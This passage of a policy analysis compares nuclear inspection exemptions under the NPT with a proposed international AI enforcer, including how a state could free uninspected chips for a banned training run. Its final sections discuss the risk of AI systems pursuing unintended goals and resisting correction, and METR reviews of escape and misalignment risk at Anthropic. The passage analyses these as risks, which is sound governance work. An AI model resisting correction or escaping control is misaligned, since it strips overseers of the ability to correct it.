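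Many governments that voted against these resolutions support others that call for safeguards throughout the Middle East without singling out Israel, so the votes do not show that most governments are content for Israel to stay outside the treaty. A United Nations (2024) summary of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 Review Conference records that NPT members urged all states outside the treaty to join without preconditions and as non-nuclear-weapon states.

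#### Israel's case

Israel argues that its neighbours must make peace with it and accept its existence before the region can establish a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, with inspections that the region's states agree among themselves. It also objects to resolutions that single it out while other states in the region break treaties they have signed. The United States has supported Israel on this, arguing that such resolutions make talks on a zone less likely.

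The region's record partly supports Israel's argument. Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria were all NPT members when the IAEA Board found them in non-compliance. Prime Minister Menachem Begin described the 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor as self-defence, because Israel believed the reactor would be used to make bombs. The discoveries in Iraq ten years later gave Israel more reason to distrust inspections. Historians still disagree about whether the attack slowed Iraq's work or led Iraq to do more of it in secret.

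This explains why Israel distrusts the NPT, but not why countries that have kept their promises, such as Jordan, should accept permanent inspections while Israel accepts them at one small reactor. When NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join and accept comprehensive safeguards. Arab governments thought this would resolve the disparity. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution to win Arab support for the extension. Israel, which had no part in that bargain, has still not joined the treaty.

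### Whether resentment changes what governments do

The NPT has 191 parties by the United Nations' count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Iranian lawmakers spoke of withdrawing after the IAEA Board censured Iran in November 2025, according to Iran International, but Iran was still a party a year later. If most governments found unequal rules intolerable, more of them should have left the treaty.

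But near-universal membership came slowly. India refused to sign in 1968, calling the treaty discriminatory. It also feared China, which already had the bomb, so it might not have joined even a fairer treaty. Argentina and Brazil objected to the inequality too, but they joined in 1995 and 1998, after civilian governments had ended their military rivalry, even though the treaty's rules had not changed.

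Membership is also a poor measure of satisfaction. A government may resent the rules but stay because it wants the trade or wants inspectors in its neighbour's plants. Researchers have therefore looked at whether unequal obligations affect other behaviour.

In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, 2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined whether disarmament by nuclear-armed states leads others to support non-proliferation. He set out ways this could happen, such as by making the rules seem fairer, and the arguments against each. One counterargument is that allies that rely on American nuclear weapons might want their own if the American arsenal shrank. Knopf concluded that there is probably a weak to moderate positive link, but that disarmament will never be the main influence on whether other states support non-proliferation. The article mostly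 assesses the logic of the arguments and does not measure the size of the effect.

In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), Matthew Kroenig looked for the effect by comparing the size of the American arsenal over several decades with other countries' attempts to get nuclear weapons, their exports of sensitive nuclear technology and their votes on non-proliferation in the Security Council. Kroenig found no relationship between arsenal size and any of the three.

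This counts against a strong link, but the method could easily miss a weak one. Every country faces the same American arsenal in a given year, so data on 150 countries over 40 years contain only 40 different arsenal sizes. The arsenal also shrank fairly steadily after 1967, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes in world politics over the same period. Governments may care more about whether the United States is negotiating than about how many old warheads it has retired.

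Other research suggests that an unequal treaty can still restrain its members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) found that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Countries with no interest in the bomb are more likely to join, so the study used governments' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. The result held after this adjustment, but it does not show whether a more equal treaty would have worked better.

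Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), used case studies to examine why countries joined the NPT and accepted later measures such as the additional protocol. She found that countries with close ties to the United States tended to accept early, while others often needed persistent diplomacy, rewards or pressure. If Gibbons is right, complaints about fairness may have done limited damage partly because the United States worked to overcome them, and they could matter more if it stopped.

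Unequal obligations do the clearest harm when states refuse the additional protocol because of them. Many of the states without a protocol have little nuclear material and have not finished the process of adopting one. Among those with substantial programmes, Brazil links its refusal to disarmament and Egypt links its refusal to Israel. The IAEA therefore has less access in both countries, though it is hard to know whether either would sign if its grievance were resolved.

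Most other protests have not affected inspections. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in 2013 over the failure to hold the Middle East conference, but it stayed in the treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration with Article VI. That treaty requires its members to keep at least the safeguards they already have.

### The 2026 Review Conference

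NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, but did not agree on a final document, which requires consensus. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) reports that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated an early draft and revised it repeatedly. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the negotiators weakened or dropped:

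- the statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely;
- references to a successor to New START and to a policy of never using nuclear weapons first;
- calls to stop producing material for weapons.

The final draft still urged the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, despite American attempts to delete that language.

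The most important remaining dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Viet saw no consensus and did not put the document forward for adoption.

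The American delegate said Iran had held the other members "hostage", while Iran accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their duty to disarm. Ireland, also speaking for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said the five nuclear-weapon states should have shown more flexibility. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five states' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

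Jiji Press attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, but the detailed accounts point more to Iran. Many non-nuclear-weapon states disliked the weakened disarmament section, yet Viet singled out the sentence on Iran as a very important reason for the impasse. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that regional disputes also caused the two previous failures. In 2015 the United States blocked a plan for a conference on a Middle Eastern zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant.

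Unequal obligations were therefore central to only one of the three failures, in 2015, when the dispute was largely about Israel. They also played a part in 2026, because Iran could say that two nuclear-armed states had bombed safeguarded facilities. Brazil warned the conference that treating such facilities as legitimate targets would weaken the reasons for accepting inspections. This may be a more serious threat to safeguards than the old complaint about disarmament, because a government that expects declared plants to be bombed has a reason to hide its own.

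The failed conferences have not reduced the IAEA's legal powers. The treaty and the safeguards agreements remain in force even when a conference adopts no final document, and the number of additional protocols in force rose from 127 at the end of 2015 to 144 in mid-2025. But members have lost a way to agree on new measures, and their next Review Conference is not until 2031.

### The case for unequal rules

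The best defence of the unequal treaty is that an equal one was not possible in 1968, because the United States and the Soviet Union would not have given up their weapons or opened them to inspectors. Without them, the treaty would have lost its main sponsors, the largest suppliers of reactors and fuel, and the governments most able to put pressure on a state that cheated. The realistic alternative was that West Germany, Japan, Sweden and others would have kept the option of building a bomb.

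A non-nuclear-weapon state could also gain from the treaty even if the five nuclear-weapon states never disarmed. Japan and South Korea have each given up the bomb in return for evidence that the other has done the same, and inspections provide that evidence whatever happens in American weapons plants.

The IAEA has depended heavily on its most powerful members. In September 1982 the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, walked out and suspended its participation for several months. It returned after receiving assurances that Israel could take part fully.

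This defence explains why the five had to keep their weapons in 1968, but it does not justify every later refusal. The governments that accepted the bargain also accepted Article VI, which treats the inequality as something to negotiate away. The defence also does not explain why the United States must keep the right to take civilian plutonium back for weapons, a right it hardly needs.

The argument also fits the two superpowers better than it fits all five nuclear-weapon states. France and China qualified for the same exemption from the start but did not join until 1992. The treaty operated without them for 22 years, so exempting them was not necessary for it to begin and was not enough at first to bring them in.

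It applies even less to India, Pakistan and Israel. The treaty offers them no exemption, and they have never joined. South Africa was in a similar position until 1991, when it joined after giving up its bombs. Its security was improving and apartheid was ending, but the treaty's unequal rules had not changed.

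## How nuclear-style exemptions would work in an AI agreement

Governments could copy the unequal arrangements of nuclear inspection in an agreement on artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted several versions of an "AI enforcer", an international body with a narrow mandate to verify and enforce limits on advanced AI, but no such body exists. If one were set up, a country that wanted to keep inspectors away from some of its computers could ask for a list of inspected sites like India's, a voluntary offer like the nuclear-weapon states', or an exclusion for military work.

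### What an AI enforcer could count

Most of the limits that researchers propose apply to training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. A run's size is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called floating-point operations or FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

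Nobody can see a training run from outside the building, so an enforcer would probably start by counting the specialised chips that large runs need. A common unit in proposals is the "H100-equivalent", named after an Nvidia chip that performs almost 10¹⁵ operations a second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. With so few manufacturers, an enforcer could follow new chips from the factory.

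It could then account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so the accounts should balance exactly, which they rarely do at plants that handle plutonium.

Accounting for every chip would not show what the chips had been doing, because the same chip can answer customers' questions one day and train a prohibited model the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to check. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025.

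An enforcer would have to catch a violation during training or soon after, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. IAEA safeguards, by contrast, follow plutonium from a listed reactor into any other plant in the country.

### A list, an offer and an exclusion

| | List of inspected data centres | Offer and selection | Military exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear model | India, Pakistan and Israel | The five nuclear-weapon states | The national security exception in the American offer |
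| What the enforcer would check | Every site on the list | The few sites it selected | Every civilian site |
| What would escape | Every site the state had not listed | Sites the state had not offered or had withdrawn, and those the enforcer had not selected | Military and intelligence sites, and any commercial work done there |
| Status of a new data centre | Outside until the state lists it | Outside until the state offers it and the enforcer selects it | Inside unless the state calls it military |

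If inspectors could visit only a list of sites, the agreement would have to specify whether the limit on training applied to the whole country or only to those sites. If the limit were as narrow as the one in India's nuclear agreement, a huge training run would be legal in any unlisted building. If it applied to the whole country, the same run would be a violation, but inspectors would have no right to look for it.

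Foreign suppliers could lengthen a country's list of inspected sites by selling it chips only for use at such sites, as exporters did with reactors. This would put pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which is building its own supply chain.

An offer would be a weaker safeguard for AI than for nuclear material, because a government could misuse a withdrawn site much sooner. If the United States withdrew a reactor from its nuclear offer, it would still need months or years to turn the fuel into weapons. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 manages about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a government that withdrew a data centre with 10,000 H100s could train an illegal model there, using 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 28 hours. An enforcer could prevent this only if the agreement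 required long notice of withdrawal and kept inspectors on the site until the notice expired.

A military exclusion would exempt the least from inspection if governments used it honestly, because every new site would be open to inspectors by default. It also has the most precedent in AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that the rules for military AI are often unpublished. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

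The word "exclusively" limits the European exclusion, because a model sold to both banks and armies remains under the Act. An exclusion for buildings would be harder to limit, because if an army rented a tenth of a commercial data centre, the government could argue that inspectors must stay out of the whole building. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

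### How a state could free chips for a prohibited run

A state could also use inspected data centres to free computing power elsewhere, much as imported uranium can free India's own uranium. For example, a hypothetical state has 500,000 H100-equivalents and has promised not to train any model above the legal ceiling. It lists civilian data centres that hold 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the enforcer may visit only those sites, leaving the other 200,000 uninspected.

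At first, a third of the listed chips are idle, and half of the unlisted chips do commercial work. The state then moves that commercial work to the listed sites.

| Use of chips | Listed, before | Listed, after | Unlisted, before | Unlisted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial work | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Government work | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Idle | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
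| Total | 300,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The inspectors now find 300,000 chips busy with permitted work, and they can truthfully report that no listed chip took part in prohibited training. Meanwhile, the state has 100,000 free chips that no inspector may visit. In general, the number of chips it can free is

F = min(S, C)

where S is the idle capacity at listed sites and C is the commercial work at unlisted ones. The time in days to complete a training run of T operations is then

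t = T ÷ (86,400 × r × F)

where r is the number of useful operations each chip performs in a second. With 100,000 chips and the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the state would pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would take about four months.

Displacement moves the state's idle capacity from places that inspectors can see to places they cannot, without adding any computing power. A determined government could get the same 100,000 chips by shutting down commercial services, but that would cost more, and its companies and their customers would notice.

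Computing work is easier to move than uranium. Much of it can move over a network within days, including to other countries. If the state rented 100,000 chips' worth of capacity abroad, it could free its own chips even with no spare capacity at home. Scher and colleagues note that their agreement would not by itself stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries, although inspectors there would monitor how the chips were used.

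However, chips are harder to stockpile for long than uranium. India can store imported uranium for a decade, but AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, and idle computing time cannot be saved. A state that wanted to keep a large uninspected stock of chips would have to keep replacing them, so an enforcer that controlled new supplies could gradually shrink that stock.

### What would limit displacement

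A register of every chip in the country, including those at closed sites, would at least show how large the gap was. *How to Catch a GPU* cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Knowing a chip's owner does not always reveal its location. Epoch AI had located only about 15 percent of the chips, although it had looked only for large facilities.

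Satellites can help find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably show data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which use around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. Even a centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a government tried to hide it.

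None of this would stop the state in the example, because it is not hiding anything. Everyone may know where its 200,000 unlisted chips are, but the enforcer needs to know what they are computing, and the agreement gives it no right to ask.

A cap on the state's total computing power would help more. The state needs 400,000 chips for its commercial and government work, so a cap at that number would leave no idle capacity, and any illegal run would interrupt that work. A looser cap of 450,000 would leave 50,000 chips free. Those chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours, but reaching 10²⁷ would take them at least about eight months. Caps are therefore much more useful against very large runs than for enforcing a low ceiling. They also depend on the register, since a government could evade a cap by hiding chips.

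An agreement could also restrict the connections between chips at closed sites. Inspectors could check the cables without learning what the military was computing, much as the Trilateral Initiative's devices were meant to keep warhead designs secret. With slow cables, the chips could still run finished models but would be poor at training new ones. This limit would become less effective as engineers learned to train models over slow connections. It also would not stop a government from using freed chips to run existing models that do AI research.

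An exemption that seemed small when governments signed the agreement could also become dangerous without any new chips, because better training methods would increase what the exempt chips could do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, 100,000 exempt chips could do after two years what would have taken 900,000 at the start.

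### What the proposals say about leading states and armed forces

The early proposals either left armed forces out or did not settle how to treat them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four possible bodies: a commission of experts, an organisation that sets safety standards, a partnership that spreads access to AI, and a joint research project on safety. Only the standards organisation resembles the IAEA, and it would "possibly" monitor states' compliance.

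*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it exempts systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues thought that civilian AI was ahead of military AI and that arms control would be slow and difficult. Their reasoning was sensible for a first agreement, but the import ban would put the least pressure on the countries whose AI others most need.

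Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty that requires every advanced AI chip to have a unique identifier and states to report the location of their chips to an international organisation. Inspectors would look mainly for large numbers of chips at undeclared sites. Such a treaty could tolerate a few missing chips but could hardly tolerate a large unlisted stock like the one in the example.

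*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to reproducing the nuclear order. A new agency would certify each country's regulation of AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. The United States would also need certification if it joined, but the import ban would have little force against it because it controls so much of the chip supply.

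#### The draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. The institute is a non-profit that believes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere, including in the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

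The draft contains neither a list nor a voluntary offer. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) and put it in a monitored facility. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The two leading states could also limit the world's yearly chip production.

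Scher and colleagues rejected letting states submit chips voluntarily. They argue that some states would refuse, and that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. The NPT has lasted even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, but they think an AI agreement could not allow such exceptions, because a single superintelligence built outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their draft therefore permits members to sabotage or bomb data centres in any country as a last resort.

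Military sites would get lighter checks but no exemption. The enforcer could use more automated equipment there and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues say the enforcer would still need to verify that no dangerous AI work was happening at these sites, and they acknowledge that different treatment could damage the agreement if other members thought it unfair. The draft does not specify how much access would be enough. Military sites might therefore become the weakest part of the system, especially as only the largest powers have many military data centres.

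The leading states' main privilege under the draft is their control over decisions. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either country could block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) on its own territory. The two together could also amend the agreement without any other member's consent, which would let them later add the exemption that the original text denies them.

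Scher and colleagues' proposal partly compensates for this. Both countries would run their own verification with satellites and intelligence, and would receive all the information the enforcer collects, which would help each watch the other. Smaller members would have no equivalent right to watch either of them.

#### Proposals from 2026

Newer work adds detail on particular problems but doesn't settle how far leading states must open up. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. They find that existing proposals pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. An agreement that exempted unlisted sites would allow more chips to stay hidden.

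Governments may also want a way out of the whole agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have accepted a limit on training, and puts preserving their sovereignty ahead of making the conditions for relaxing the limit easy to verify. Under Finke's proposal, a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest large data centre so far took to build. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A leading state would find Finke's version much easier to accept, but could also leave much more easily with its computing power intact.

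*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues against exempting military AI. It says military systems especially need verification by several countries, since existing AI commitments rely on states and companies checking themselves. It also suggests that computing power may predict risk better for military AI than for AI in general, which would make limits on chips more useful for military AI. Researchers have yet to test this hypothesis.

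### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Existing international commitments on AI are far looser than any of these drafts. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign, although the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

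The signatories of Macron's Paris Call agreed to develop common methods for evaluating advanced models, share information about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training. The declaration does not limit training, require a count of chips or create an inspectorate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

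The Paris Call commits its signatories to independent evaluation by third parties, but it requires developers to support such evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This gives an outside evaluator less power than the IAEA has under a voluntary offer. The United States cannot veto the IAEA's choice of facilities from the US list, whereas a company that signed the Paris Call can argue each time that an evaluation is not appropriate.

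Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the framework should include common ways to verify risks, and that the companies building AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

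The UN chief's call for independent oversight does not bind any government, and it leaves open whether oversight would cover military systems and who could refuse an inspection. The United States had taken a different approach in September, when President Trump brought together leading technology executives, who signed an agreement. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes that agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation.

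## Whether an AI enforcer could exempt the leading powers

None of the AI commitments that governments made in 2026 would let foreign inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. Governments that want an AI enforcer may therefore consider copying the NPT, which put inspection duties on most countries and exempted the strongest. The case for doing so runs as follows:

1. No enforcer can exist without the support of the leading powers, the United States and China.
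2. The leading powers will not accept full inspection of their own AI work.
3. An enforcer that inspects only other countries is better than none.
4. Therefore, governments should create an enforcer and exempt the leading powers.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which justify exempting a government only from the inspections it refuses. A government that refuses full inspection may still accept more limited inspection. The third premise needs the most scrutiny, because the value of partial coverage depends on what the enforcer is meant to prevent.

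### Whether an enforcer needs both powers

The United States could stop almost any enforcer from working, because its companies design most AI chips and most of the chips are on its territory. Most are made in Taiwan. Taiwan and other suppliers could in theory refuse to sell to any country that kept inspectors out, as nuclear exporters did with India. But Taiwan and its chipmaker TSMC are unlikely to refuse the United States, because Taiwan relies on American arms and TSMC relies on American customers.

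They could more easily try it on China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. An enforcer could start without China, as the NPT did, and later offer it chips in return for inspections.

American export controls already restrict China's supply of AI chips, but smugglers get around them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. An enforcer without China would also leave out America's closest competitor, whose developers have kept up with far fewer chips.

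So the first premise is nearly certain for the United States and plausible for China. But it shows only that the enforcer needs their support, which governments might win by offering something other than an exemption. For example, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the two countries control of its council but holds them to the same training limit as everyone else.

### What the two powers would accept

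The diplomacy of late 2026 supports the second premise, at least for now. At a summit in September, the US and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Within days, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His accord with six American companies is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

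In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. Such a promise would be very hard to check without access to military systems, which neither leader has offered.

A government may accept some inspections it would otherwise refuse if it gets something in return, as the warhead inspections under New START showed. American AI companies have also let outsiders examine some of their work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study, which examined the risk of AI agents inside the companies escaping control.

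These companies invited an American organisation that they knew, and they would object far more to a Chinese inspector. Full inspection therefore looks out of reach at present. The evidence does not show that the two powers would refuse every kind of inspection, which is the premise of a complete exemption.

### How much computing power the enforcer would cover

The share of the world's AI computing power that an enforcer covers is a reasonable first measure of its reach. If *u* is the American share and *c* the Chinese share, an enforcer that exempted both countries would cover

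C = 1 − u − c

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. An enforcer that exempted both countries would cover only the remaining 18 percent or so.

| Measure | United States | China | Covered by the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
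| Computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | about 10%, if its share did not change | about 12% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Projection for 2031 | about 69% | 15% | about 16% |

The American figure for early 2026 comes from *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on Epoch AI's findings. Epoch AI also published the 2025 comparison, and the projection comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. All the estimates for China are uncertain. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because outsiders can verify only some of China's systems. If China has more computing power than estimated, the enforcer's share is smaller.

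Eighteen percent is still a lot of computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the enforcer would cover roughly 3 million. That is enough for about 30 clusters of 100,000 chips, each able to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations within months. An enforcer that prevented such runs in dozens of countries would be useful.

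The treaty would have to specify whether the exemption depended on where a data centre was or on who owned it. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is outside the United States. If the exemption depended on ownership, inspectors could not enter an American company's data centre in Malaysia or Ireland, and inspections would cover a smaller share of the world's computing power. If it depended on location, inspectors could enter, but the company could move sensitive work back to the United States.

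Chips are also a poor guide to where the most advanced work happens. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories. Large training runs are distributed far more unevenly than chips. Poleg, in *Old/New*, added up the estimated computation behind the notable models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation at the frontier. An enforcer that exempted both countries might therefore miss almost all of the most advanced training, even though it monitored almost a fifth of the chips.

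### Where the danger lies

Whether this coverage is worth having depends on how much of the danger comes from the exempt countries. Call the total danger without an enforcer 1, and let *e* be the share from the exempt countries. Suppose the enforcer removes a fraction *d* of the danger elsewhere, while the exemption raises the danger inside the exempt countries by a fraction *a*. The danger that remains is

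D = e(1 + a) + (1 − e)(1 − d)

Partial coverage beats none only if (1 − e)d is greater than ea.

If 20 percent of the danger comes from the exempt countries and the enforcer removes 80 percent of the rest, the total falls by 64 percent when *a* is zero. If 95 percent comes from the exempt countries, the same enforcer cuts the total by only 4 percent. In that case, a rise of just over 4 percent in the danger from the exempt countries would cancel the benefit. Such a rise is easy to imagine, because companies might move risky projects into those countries and governments might relax once a treaty existed.

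As these illustrative numbers show, people who agree about the politics can disagree about exemption because some worry mainly about dangerous AI spreading to more actors, and others about its developers losing control of it.

#### If the danger is spread

Exempting the five nuclear-weapon states did little to undermine the NPT's aim, because keeping the bomb from other countries still limited how many governments could start a nuclear war. Someone who worries that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, or that many small states will use it for cyberattacks, can defend exempting the leading powers in the same way.

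The nuclear comparison weakens because a trained model is easy to copy. Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

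Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI found that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Even ten months is short compared with the 15 years between the first Soviet nuclear test and the first Chinese one.

Both of the leading open-weight models that Raschka identifies come from countries that would be exempt. Even if an enforcer stopped every other country from training such a model, people there could still download one. To stop dangerous models from spreading, the exempt powers would at least need to be strictly barred from publishing models above an agreed level of danger, much as the NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons. Publication is easy to detect, so this ban would need few inspections,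 although stolen models could still spread.

#### If the danger is loss of control

An AI system might pursue goals that its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. This "loss of control" could begin during training or internal use, before anyone outside the company has seen the model. If only the most capable systems can do great harm in this way, the danger arises mainly in the exempt countries, and *e* is close to 1.

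The best public evidence about a leading developer comes from reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment (a broad tendency to act against people's intentions). Only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model at the time.

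In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

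The low risk is a fair argument for an exemption, but it depends on the models' limited ability, so it weakens as more capable models appear. Those models would come from the companies that the enforcer could not inspect. METR examined only one American developer, so its findings do not show how careful other American or Chinese developers are.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November METR published two more studies based on much wider access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses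 that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

Voluntary access can therefore produce real findings, including unwelcome ones, but other governments would have to take much of the evidence on trust. West Germany and Japan raised the same worry about rivals over nuclear inspections in 1967.

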